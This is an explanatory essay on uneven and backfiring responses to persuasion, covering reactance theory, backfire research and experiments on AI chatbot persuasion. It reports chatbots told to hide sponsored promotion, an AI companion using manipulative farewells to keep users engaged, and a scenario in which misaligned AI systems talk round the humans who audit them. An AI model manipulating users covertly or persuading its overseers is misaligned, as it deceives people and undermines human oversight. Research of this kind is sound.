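# Uneven and backfiring responses to persuasion, and what they mean for the risk of AI manipulation

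## The question and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on it for decades. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now try to persuade millions of people at once and answer each person's objections as they come up. How much influence they could have depends partly on how well they argue and partly on how people respond. Some people shift a lot, many hardly shift, and some may move the opposite way.

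Fears about AI manipulation often treat the public as a single passive group whose response depends only on the persuader's skill. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, predicted that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that super-persuasive machines would "one-shot" a great many people, perhaps including himself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes both remarks and replies that strong results in studies have not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, is similarly doubtful about the most apocalyptic forecasts, in which people cannot resist AI persuasion at all.

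Persuasion research has produced mixed results. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an early essay on the threat, reviewed studies of propaganda and misinformation and found effects of around one or two percentage points of vote share, though mostly from slight exposure, such as a few minutes of television a week. A percentage point is one unit on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement or, for a yes-or-no outcome, one person in a hundred. Chatbots have had much larger effects in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with a leading AI model raised agreement with a policy by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. But among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Retention, the share of the immediate effect that remained,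 was 14%.

The setting affects how much people are persuaded at least as much as the persuader does. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved answers to a yes-or-no policy question by 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21. Persuasion can also backfire. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, cite earlier work in which a chatbot whose values clashed with the user's sometimes pushed that user further away.

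This unevenness could make AI manipulation less dangerous, or dangerous in a different way. Which is true depends on the harm and on what the published averages leave out, so it helps to know how researchers arrive at those averages.

### From ratings to an average effect

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues follow the usual pattern. Participants first rated a policy position by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers. A computer then randomly assigned each participant to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. Afterwards, all participants rated the policy again.

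Random assignment is important because people who seek out an argument about immigration differ from people who avoid one. If participants chose their own conversations, nobody could separate the effect of the conversation from those existing differences. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways the researchers did not measure, so a later gap larger than chance would produce comes from the conversation.

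In an invented example with eight people, Ana's three answers before the conversation are 10, 20 and 30, so she starts at 20.

| Person | Conversation | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | persuasive | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| Ben | persuasive | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Carla | persuasive | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Dev | persuasive | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| Ella | travel | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| Finn | travel | 45 | 45 | 0 |
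| Grace | travel | 55 | 59 | +4 |
| Hugo | travel | 75 | 74 | −1 |

Both groups start at a mean of 50. The persuasive group ends at 59 and the travel group, the control, ends at 52. The average effect is the difference between these final means, 7 percentage points. The persuasive group's own rise of 9 points overstates the effect, because the travel group also rises by 2 points without hearing any argument. People reconsider when asked the same question twice, and some guess what the researchers hope to see.

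With four people in each group, a gap of 7 could easily be luck. Real experiments need hundreds or thousands of participants, and even then the estimates are imprecise. The 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their follow-up survey, which 2,782 people answered, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3, roughly the range of values compatible with the data.

Researchers can measure persuasion from the final ratings alone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 people, defines the persuasive effect as the difference in mean opinion afterwards between people who had the persuasive conversation and those who did not. Ratings from before the conversation make the estimate more precise, since most people's opinions barely change over half an hour. In the control group of Frantzi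 and colleagues, first and second ratings correlated at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The first ratings also let researchers group people by their initial opinions.

The meaning of a measured effect depends on what the control group did. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had the control group chat with an AI about travel, because half of the topics concerned chatbots and using one might have changed people's minds about them. Frantzi and colleagues had their control group record a short statement of their own views, so that the effect of thinking the issue through would not be attributed to the chatbot. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), the control group read information cards slanted towards one side. That study therefore measures how much more a chatbot persuades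 people than one-sided reading material does, which is a harder test than comparing it with a chat about travel.

The word "control" can also mislead. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), all 1,500 participants talked to the same persuasive chatbot, and the control group differed only in seeing no warning label. The 12.6-point attitude shift reported for that group is therefore a before-and-after shift, like the 9 in the example above, and probably includes some drift. The experiment was designed to measure the effect of disclosure, and it provides a clean comparison for that. People who read that the chatbot meant to persuade them, and how, moved 6.8 points less than people who read only that it was an AI.

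For yes-or-no outcomes, the subtraction uses shares of people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how many people picked a sponsored book when one in five books was sponsored. In one version of the experiment 22.4% did, about what random picking would produce, and in another 61.2% did. The difference is 39 percentage points, or 39 more people in every hundred. Points on an agreement scale instead measure how far opinions move. If average support for a policy rises by 10 points on such a scale, few or many people may have switched from "no" to "yes", depending on how many started near the middle.

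An average effect also applies only to the kind of exposure that was tested. Participants in most of these studies are paid to sit through a conversation about politics. Kalla argues that chatbots outside a study cannot make anyone do that, so survey experiments probably overstate the political danger. They may also understate it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts building relationships, capturing attention and reshaping what people want as persuasion too, and 15 minutes of text about one policy involves little of that.

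### Individuals, subgroups and heterogeneity

Dev's rating fell four points, to 76, after a conversation in favour of the policy, but this does not show whether the chatbot pushed Dev away. If Dev had been randomly assigned to the travel chat, the rating might have ended at 80, in which case the persuasive conversation lowered it by four points. Or it might have drifted down to 70, in which case the conversation left it six points higher than it would otherwise have been. The individual effect is the difference a message makes to one person. Nobody can observe it directly, because the same person cannot both get the message and not get it.

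Backfire happens when a message leaves a person or group further from the message's aim than they would have been without it. Some authors call this backlash or a boomerang effect. A fall in someone's rating is not enough to show backfire, because it might have fallen without the message. Anger is not enough either, although it is part of one well-known explanation, reactance, which is the irritation and counter-arguing that arise when people feel a message threatens their freedom to choose.

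The same problem affects figures that look like measurements of individuals. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, participants discussed US political issues with ordinary chatbots. Their ratings afterwards differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points on a 0 to 10 scale, counting moves in both directions, and 44% said the conversation had changed their views. But the 0.94-point average mixes real effects with the random variation found in any repeated survey, and the 44% figure relies on people's own reports, which may be wrong.

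Heterogeneity is the variation in effects from person to person, and an average gives very little information about it. An average effect of 7 points could mean that everyone moved 7 points towards the message, that one person in four moved 28 points and the rest didn't move, or that half the public moved 20 points towards the message and the other half moved 6 points away. The difference matters a good deal to persuaders and to anyone worried about them.

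Researchers can partly measure how persuasion varies between people by looking at subgroups. A subgroup effect is the average effect among people who share a measured trait, such as age or party, and it is calculated with the same subtraction within that group. Frantzi and colleagues instructed a chatbot to take the position that feminism has not gone far enough. The chatbot moved opinion by about one point on a 0 to 10 scale, and the effect was larger by roughly a quarter of a point for each extra point of initial disagreement. Age and gender made no significant difference.

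Subgroup results can mislead. Someone who already rates a policy at 96 out of 100 can rise by only 4 points, however good the argument, and someone at 100 can only stay there or fall. This ceiling effect can make supporters look resistant to persuasion when the scale leaves them little or no room to rise. Subgroups also reflect only the traits that researchers recorded. Two women of the same age and party may react in opposite ways to the same message, and their subgroup's average hides this just as the overall average does. Estimating the remaining variation requires statistical analysis of how widely the ratings spread.

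Being easy to persuade in general is different from being easy to persuade on a particular subject. Persuadability means how far a person generally tends to move when someone tries to persuade them. If different messages worked on different people, responses to each message could vary a great deal even if nobody was especially persuadable. A persuader could exploit the two cases in different ways. Microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to choose which message to send to whom. Personalisation means using data about one person to write or adapt a message or conversation for them.

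### Persuasion and manipulation

A large effect is not necessarily a bad one. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's decision-making. Manipulation is a harmful process whatever its outcome, because it undermines people's ability to decide for themselves. Rational persuasion can also lead to harmful outcomes. For example, a chatbot may give someone good reasons to eat more healthily and inadvertently set off an eating disorder.

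In practice the two kinds of persuasion are mixed, as when a fitness coach cites medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. Partly for this reason, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses "persuasion" for both kinds, while other authors reserve it for the rational kind. Most experiments measure how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed, but not the method used to persuade them. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

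### Six scenarios

A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause harm, by what steps, to whom, and how large the harm would be. People writing about AI persuasion use at least six threat models and often fail to distinguish them.

- Swinging a close vote. A campaign or a foreign government shifts a small share of voters where a small share decides the result. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), Jessica Brandt describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a candidate for the US Senate in Texas.
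- Moving mass opinion far. A state, company or movement carries most of a population to views it would otherwise reject. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives stable authoritarianism as one possible end point.
- Exploiting a susceptible few. Most people shrug the system off, but it does grave damage to a minority, for instance through fraud, self-harm or violence. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality and knowledge of the subject among the things that affect susceptibility.
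- Swaying a handful of powerful people. The targets are officials, executives or the staff who oversee AI itself. In their 2026 paper Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with misaligned objectives, meaning goals at odds with those of the people in charge, could talk round the humans who audit them.
- Dividing or demobilising a public. The persuader needs nobody's agreement, only enough hostility or distrust to set groups against each other or keep people at home on election day. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, warn of AI-generated material that confuses voters and officials and breeds mistrust.
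- Slow influence through everyday assistants. The chatbots that people consult for work, news and advice lean one way for months or years, by design or as a by-product of training. When Frantzi and colleagues gave a chatbot no position to defend, a conversation with it still moved opinion on feminism by about a third of a point on their 0 to 10 scale.

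## Reactance: why people resist being pushed

People sometimes reject a good argument because they feel pushed to accept it. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm named the motive behind this response "reactance". Researchers still use his theory of it to explain why forceful messages often do worse than gentle ones. If the theory is right, people have a defence against manipulation that gets stronger as the persuader pushes harder. How much it protects them depends on how strong the reaction is and what triggers it.

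### Brehm's theory

According to the handbook chapter *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, Brehm's two main assumptions were that people believe they are free to do certain things, and that they are often motivated to restore one of these freedoms when something threatens or removes it. Later researchers divide the process into four steps.

Suppose a poster tells Iris, a commuter, that she must stop driving to work. Iris believes she is free to choose how she travels. If she notices that the poster is pressuring her, she perceives a threat to that freedom. The threat produces reactance, a motivation to get the freedom back, which is stronger the more she cares about driving. In the last step, called restoration, Iris can regain her freedom directly by driving even more. She can also regain it indirectly, and *When Visual Communication Backfires* (Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues, 2025)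 lists several ways: rejecting the message, disparaging its sender, or denying that there is any threat.

Only the direct route takes Iris further from the campaigners' aim. If she decides the campaigners are hypocrites and drives as much as before, the poster has failed but not backfired.

The freedom at stake can also be the freedom to hold an opinion, change it, or take no position. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, point out that this is why people may resent advice that they agree with or that would do them good. They also describe two other motives for resisting, reluctance to change and fear of deception. A smoker who ignores a warning may just find it hard to quit, so a failed message is not in itself evidence of reactance.

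### Measuring reactance

Researchers at first treated reactance as something they could infer but not measure. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed measuring it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message, and most studies now do so. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* (Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues, 2021) used typical questions. People rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about threat ("The message tried to pressure me"), anger ("This message makes me feel irritated") and negative thoughts ("The thoughts I had while watching this video were mostly unfavorable").

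The 4,013 British participants each watched a short animated video. Three groups saw versions of a film about eating less sugar, one saw a film about sunscreen, and one saw a film about earthquakes that recommended nothing. Average reactance was 1.56 after the earthquake film, 1.76 after the sunscreen film and about 2 after the sugar films. People reported a little irritation even when the film gave no advice. Health advice provoked more, even in a gentle cartoon, but the averages stayed well below the midpoint of the scale.

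According to *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang*, poor arguments and personal insults produce the same mixture of anger and negative thoughts. A high score on this measure may therefore just mean that someone disliked a bad message. Careful researchers measure the perceived threat separately and check whether it predicts the anger and negative thoughts.

Messages that threaten people's freedom tend to provoke reactance, and reactance tends to make those messages less persuasive. Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies put the link from threat to reactance at 0.37 and the link from reactance to persuasion at −0.30, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 a perfect one. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found somewhat weaker links with persuasion.

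Bünzli and colleagues tested the whole chain in two experiments with posters urging people to travel in ways that emit less carbon dioxide. They kept the words the same and changed the picture. Some posters showed a man who looked either angry or happy, and some showed a man photographed either from below or at eye level. Others showed either a crossed-out picture of smoky traffic beside a ticked picture of a train, or a single picture. In the first experiment, with 240 Swiss participants, the angry face raised perceived threat by 0.55 points on a 5-point scale, the low camera angle by 0.25 and the paired pictures by 0.77. The researchers then calculated path coefficients, which give the expected change in one measure, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation.

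| Evidence | Threat to reactance | Reactance to persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rains's meta-analysis | 0.37 | −0.30 |
| *Message effects on psychological reactance* | not given | −0.23 for anger, −0.18 for negative thoughts |
| Bünzli and colleagues, first experiment | 0.38 to 0.49 | −0.21 to −0.52 |
| Bünzli and colleagues, second experiment, comparing messages | 0.53 | −0.59 |

Results vary a good deal around the averages. In the first poster experiment, people reported no threat or reactance in 500 of the 1,440 ratings. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found that results differed widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), an account of that work, describes the link between reactance and persuasion as consistent but relatively weak.

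### Why less persuasion need not mean backfire

A negative coefficient between reactance and persuasion means that, among people who all saw a message, those who felt more reactance were persuaded less. It is not evidence that irritated people move the opposite way. Suppose average support for a policy is 50 among people who saw nothing, 58 among those who read a forceful message calmly, and 52 among those whom it annoyed. The coefficient is negative because the annoyed readers support the policy less than the calm ones, but their support is still 2 points higher than that of people who saw nothing.

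The poster experiments cannot show a reversal because they had no comparison group that received no message. They also measured how persuasive people thought the posters were, which may differ from how much the posters persuaded them. People who already disliked the cause may have been both angrier and less inclined to rate the posters as persuasive. Bünzli and colleagues tested a different causal order and found that it did not fit the data better, but this cannot rule out a shared cause.

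The pooled figures give a rough estimate of how much forceful wording weakens a message. *Message effects on psychological reactance* puts the link from forceful language to reactance at 0.20. Multiplying this by Rains's −0.30 for the link from reactance to persuasion gives −0.06, assuming that wording affects persuasion only through reactance. With two groups of equal size, that is a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations, or 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale if the standard deviation is 25. A message that would gain 10 points when worded gently would gain about 7 when worded forcefully. On these figures, a forceful message would backfire only if its gentle version gained less than 3 points, so weak messages are more likely to backfire. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, pooled experiments on one contested subject, climate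 change, and found no evidence of backfire.

### What raises and lowers it

Commands are the best-known trigger of reactance. In the studies that Ma and colleagues reviewed, threatening messages typically used words such as "must" and "have to", while milder ones used "could" or "consider". Adding more forceful features did not reliably increase reactance. Sometimes forceful wording has very little effect. In *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, an experiment on organ donation with 1,350 people, forceful wording raised the average threat rating from 2.03 to 2.25 in one pair of messages and from 2.15 to 2.28 in another, and anger and counter-arguing hardly changed.

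Chatbots can provoke reactance with their wording too. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 Americans to imagine they were about to do something unwise or antisocial, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure, and to tell a chatbot about it. The chatbot bluntly told some participants that they should not do it. With others, it either politely suggested an alternative or let its disapproval slip as if by accident, then corrected itself.

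| Chatbot's style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blunt | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| Accidental slip | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

*Average ratings on 7-point scales, from Cox and colleagues.*

The polite chatbot did best on all three measures, although participants found it rather dull. The pretended slip annoyed people about as much as a plain order. Since participants were playing a role and rated persuasiveness themselves, the experiment is better evidence about irritation than about what people would really eat. Cox and colleagues also cite earlier work that tested a direct request followed by a reminder that the listener was free to refuse. It felt less threatening than either a direct or a polite request alone, and more people complied with it.

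People also resist more when they can see that a message is meant to persuade them. Warning them about the message encourages them to prepare counter-arguments, and Fransen and colleagues report that the warning works better when it comes longer before the message. People argue less against stories because a story's purpose is harder to see, but this advantage can disappear if something in the story reveals it. Choosing an unthreatening messenger is a less dependable way to reduce resistance. Hachaturyan and colleagues had a child, her mother or a doctor narrate the sugar film, expecting the child to provoke the least reactance, but found no such benefit.

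People also differ in how readily they feel pushed. Psychologists call this tendency trait reactance and measure it with statements such as "I resist the attempts of others to influence me." Younger people tend to show more reactance than older people. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* pooled 13 controlled studies of 1,208 patients and found that highly reactant patients did much better with less directive therapists, by about 0.8 standard deviations. High trait reactance is therefore different from low persuadability, because someone who resists orders may still be strongly influenced when nobody seems to be giving any.

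Conservatives in the first poster experiment rated the threat about 0.7 points higher than liberals did, whichever picture they saw. They may dislike persuasion more in general, or they may dislike this particular cause. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because every poster argued for cutting emissions.

### Whether AI persuaders provoke reactance

An AI persuader could set off reactance by trying to persuade, by being an AI, or both. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested the two separately in experiments with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants named a political issue they cared about and read about an opposing campaign that wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and whether they would talk to a human or a chatbot.

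Outreach that aimed to persuade raised perceived threat to freedom by 0.87 points on a 7-point scale in the United States and 0.79 in Britain. Using a chatbot raised it by only 0.19 and 0.27. People also found chatbot outreach about half a point less acceptable and thought worse of the organisation behind it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute this mainly to a belief that machines should not do this job, which is a different objection from feeling pushed. They had also expected a persuasive chatbot to be especially offensive, but the effects of persuasion and chatbot use did not reinforce each other.

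Despite their disapproval, people in both countries were on average almost equally willing to talk to a human and a chatbot. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the chatbot. Participants only imagined being contacted, so these experiments show how people judge AI campaigning but not how much it would persuade them.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether knowing that an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Support rose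 by an average of 9.74 points after participants read the argument. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so a drop of much more than 2 points is unlikely.

This result may not generalise far. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had strong views, so participants had less reason to defend their freedom to make up their own minds. Calling the AI an expert may also have lent it authority. Older participants did respond worse to the AI label than to the human one, but reactance tends to be stronger in the young, so this looks more like distrust of AI than reactance.

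Other studies have found larger penalties. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, and another in which disclosure mattered little when the message suited the reader's personality. The findings may differ partly because researchers measure different things, since people can rate a political message poorly and still move towards its position.

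A label that discloses a persuader's aim may provoke more resistance than one that only identifies it as an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment points that way, and the idea fits Brehm's theory that people resist because they feel pressured.

Even when an AI's manipulation makes people angry, the anger may not protect them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a normal farewell, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot pretended to grab them by the arm and told them they were not going, they stayed for 63 seconds. A third of the replies to this message that the researchers examined were hostile, and anger helped explain why people wrote more. Arguing with the chatbot may have restored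 their sense of freedom, but it also gave the app the extra engagement the message was meant to produce.

A gentler tactic worked even better. People stayed for 98 seconds when the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them before they left, and only 4% of the replies examined were hostile. But in a later experiment, the manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the farewells were needy or coercive.

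### When nobody notices

Brehm's second step requires a person to perceive a threat. Someone who does not notice a persuasion attempt has nothing to react against, and people are poor at noticing when a chatbot is steering them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the experiment with sponsored books, also tested an open and a concealed version of the chatbot's sales pitch. In the open version, shoppers learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. In the concealed version, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

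| Sales pitch | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special instruction about disclosure | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Open, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of the books each shopper named as promoted that really were promoted. Shoppers who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22% of shoppers noticed any bias in the version without special instructions, and 15% did in the concealed one. Those who noticed could usually tell which books the chatbot had favoured.

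Openness slightly reduced the share of shoppers who picked a sponsored book, from 61.2% to 55.5%. That drop could be due to chance, though the researchers had designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one. Concealment reduced the share more, because the chatbot made less use of some of its most effective tactics, such as tailoring its praise to the shopper and dismissing rival books. Even so, the share was nearly double that for an ordinary search page. A seller interested only in sales would do better to be open, but one that needed to avoid detection could still have a substantial effect on what shoppers chose.

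After choosing, shoppers could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it. The researchers then revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. The researchers interpret this as reactance, but they did not measure anger. The drop could equally be a sensible second thought, since learning that a recommendation was biased is a good reason to trust it less. The large majority of shoppers who first kept their book still kept it after the reveal.

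A message that avoids notice can still be weak. Kalla's stealth chatbot, for example, barely changed people's answers. But a persuader can also be open without giving orders. Cox and colleagues made their blunt chatbot polite by changing its written instructions, and a company or campaign could do the same at almost no cost.

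## How often messages backfire

Reactance could in principle push people away from a message's aim. For several years, many journalists and scholars believed that messages often backfired, at least when they presented people with facts that contradicted their politics. Larger experiments have since found very little backfire of this kind. The better evidence for backfire now concerns messages that say which politician or official supports something, rather than messages that give facts or arguments.

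### The Iraq experiment

The belief comes mainly from experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006. In the experiments, reported in *When Corrections Fail* (2010), American students read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also contained a correction.

The best-known article quoted President George W. Bush implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. The correction came from the Duelfer Report, an official investigation that concluded Iraq had no such weapons (*Nudges in a post-truth world*). According to the newspaper's summary, which Nyhan quotes in *Corrections research in Washington Post*, 34% of conservatives who read only the claim thought Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the invasion, while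 64% of those who also read the correction thought Iraq really had the weapons.

The students rated their agreement with the false claim from 1 to 5 and placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Nyhan and Reifler then estimated how the effect of the correction changed with ideology:

effect of the correction = b₁ + b₃ × ideology

In an invented example, ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative), b₁ is −0.2 and b₃ is 0.3. The correction then lowers belief in the false claim by 1.1 points among the most liberal students and by 0.2 among centrists, but raises it by 0.7 among the most conservative. Nyhan and Reifler called such a rise a backfire effect. They suggested that people who meet unwelcome facts search their memories for counter-arguments, and may end up with more reasons in mind for their original belief than before.

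Even in these early experiments the effect was inconsistent. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, counts backfire in two of the five studies. According to *Processing political misinformation*, when Nyhan and Reifler tested an Iraq correction again in 2006, it made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. They thought conservatives cared less about the war by then, but a fluke in the first experiment would also explain the change.

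### Larger experiments

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for backfire on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, including polarised ones where backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections triggered backfire.

An earlier version of the paper, which Poynter (2016) reported on, covered 36 issues and 8,100 people. Wood and Porter detected backfire on only one issue, the Iraqi weapons. If none of the 36 corrections had any effect, about one would still appear to backfire by chance, because the usual significance threshold produces false positives 2.5% of the time in each direction. Chance may not fully explain the result, since the one issue was Iraq again, but backfire was still rare.

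These experiments tested factual beliefs, but people may defend their opinions more strongly. To test this, Guess and Coppock (2018) ran three experiments that measured opinions as well as factual beliefs, reported in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* They first surveyed participants to learn which side each was on, then later invited them back and randomly varied the evidence or arguments each person saw.

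The first experiment, on gun control, involved 2,122 Americans and began about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. Participants saw graphs from a fictitious academic article about gun laws and gun deaths. Evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by about 7 points among people who had favoured them and about 3 points among people who had opposed them, though only the drop among supporters was clearly larger than chance would explain. Evidence for gun control barely changed support in either group.

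In the second experiment, 1,170 people watched pairs of videos about the minimum wage. Two videos in favour of an increase raised the hourly wage people wanted by $0.60 among initial opponents and $1.40 among initial supporters. Two videos against an increase lowered it by $0.70 and $1.70, respectively.

The third experiment reused materials from a famous 1979 study, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read mixed evidence about whether it deters crime and reported moving further apart. Guess and Coppock recruited 683 people and added groups who saw evidence that pointed only one way. Replacing two studies that contradicted deterrence with two that supported it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a 7-point scale among both supporters and opponents.

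Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates showed views moving in the direction of the evidence. The exception was a slight rise in support for gun control policies among people who already favoured them and saw evidence against them, which could easily be due to chance. Because the same people answered related questions, the 24 estimates are weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would be. They still make backfire among supporters or opponents as a whole unlikely.

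A smaller group might have moved against the evidence without showing up in these averages. To look for one, Guess and Coppock used a machine-learning method called Bayesian additive regression trees. It splits people by traits such as party and ideology, then uses those traits to predict the effect on each person. It predicted a positive effect for 93% of people when they saw evidence in favour of a policy, and a negative effect for 77% when they saw evidence against. The remaining predictions went against the evidence, but each had a range of uncertainty that included zero.

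Even this search cannot rule out that some people backfired, because it covers only the traits the researchers recorded. A clear reversal in a group's average would show that some members backfired, but some can also backfire when the average moves in the intended direction. Guess and Coppock add that people who don't backfire when reading a dry summary of academic research might still backfire when arguing with an opponent, or in disputes where the two sides routinely insult each other.

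By 2021 Nyhan had concluded that backfire effects were "extremely rare in practice" and that media coverage had exaggerated the original finding. False beliefs do last, though. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan argues that such beliefs last because corrections reach few of the people who hold them and often wear off, while politicians and sympathetic media keep repeating the false claims. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who accepted that he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. Someone who compared only the polls from before 2011 and from 2012 would have wrongly concluded that the certificate had no effect.

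Later work supports this view. Porter and Wood (2024), in *Factual corrections*, review the research and call backfire exceedingly rare and possibly a product of study design. They also find that corrections usually change people's beliefs but have little effect on related attitudes or behaviour. Other researchers had proposed that repeating a myth to deny it might make it more familiar, and so more believable. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* used better measures to repeat an experiment that had seemed to show this effect with vaccine myths, and failed to reproduce it.

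### The best cases for backfire

The most convincing evidence on the other side includes a field experiment on Twitter. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) recruited 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who visited the site at least three times a week. They offered a randomly selected group of these participants $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account shared 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposite side of politics.

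Republicans who received the offer became more conservative than Republicans in the control group by 0.12 points on a 7-point scale, equivalent to 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Democrats who received it became more liberal by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Bail and colleagues also report an effect of 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every weekly question about the posts correctly, but only 53 people did so, and the calculation attributes the whole group's shift to them.

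This result is hard to dismiss as a measurement error because the experiment had a randomly chosen control group and measured opinion with ten questions, and Bail and colleagues had registered in advance their prediction that backfire would be more likely among conservatives. They could not identify the cause. Republicans may have reacted against the arguments, against the politicians and commentators who made them, or to seeing more politics than usual. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites a contrasting two-month experiment on Facebook, in which following news outlets from the other side reduced hostility between the parties. Both findings could be right, since hostility is different from policy opinion.

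*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) found larger reversals. Its 10 experiments, run between 2020 and 2022 with 85,191 Americans, tested which messages made people more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine or follow advice on masks. Some messages said a well-known person endorsed the vaccine, some mentioned official guidance or rules, and some gave information about the virus and vaccines.

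| Message | Average effect (pp) | Difference between parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump endorses vaccine, October 2020 | −9.2 | Negative for Democrats, positive for strong Republicans |
| Fauci endorses vaccine, October 2020 | +5.5 | None clear |
| Biden endorses vaccine, April 2021 | −9.7 | None clear |
| Obama endorses vaccine, April 2021 | −10.9 | None clear |
| Official mask guidance, June 2021 | +6.0 | None clear |
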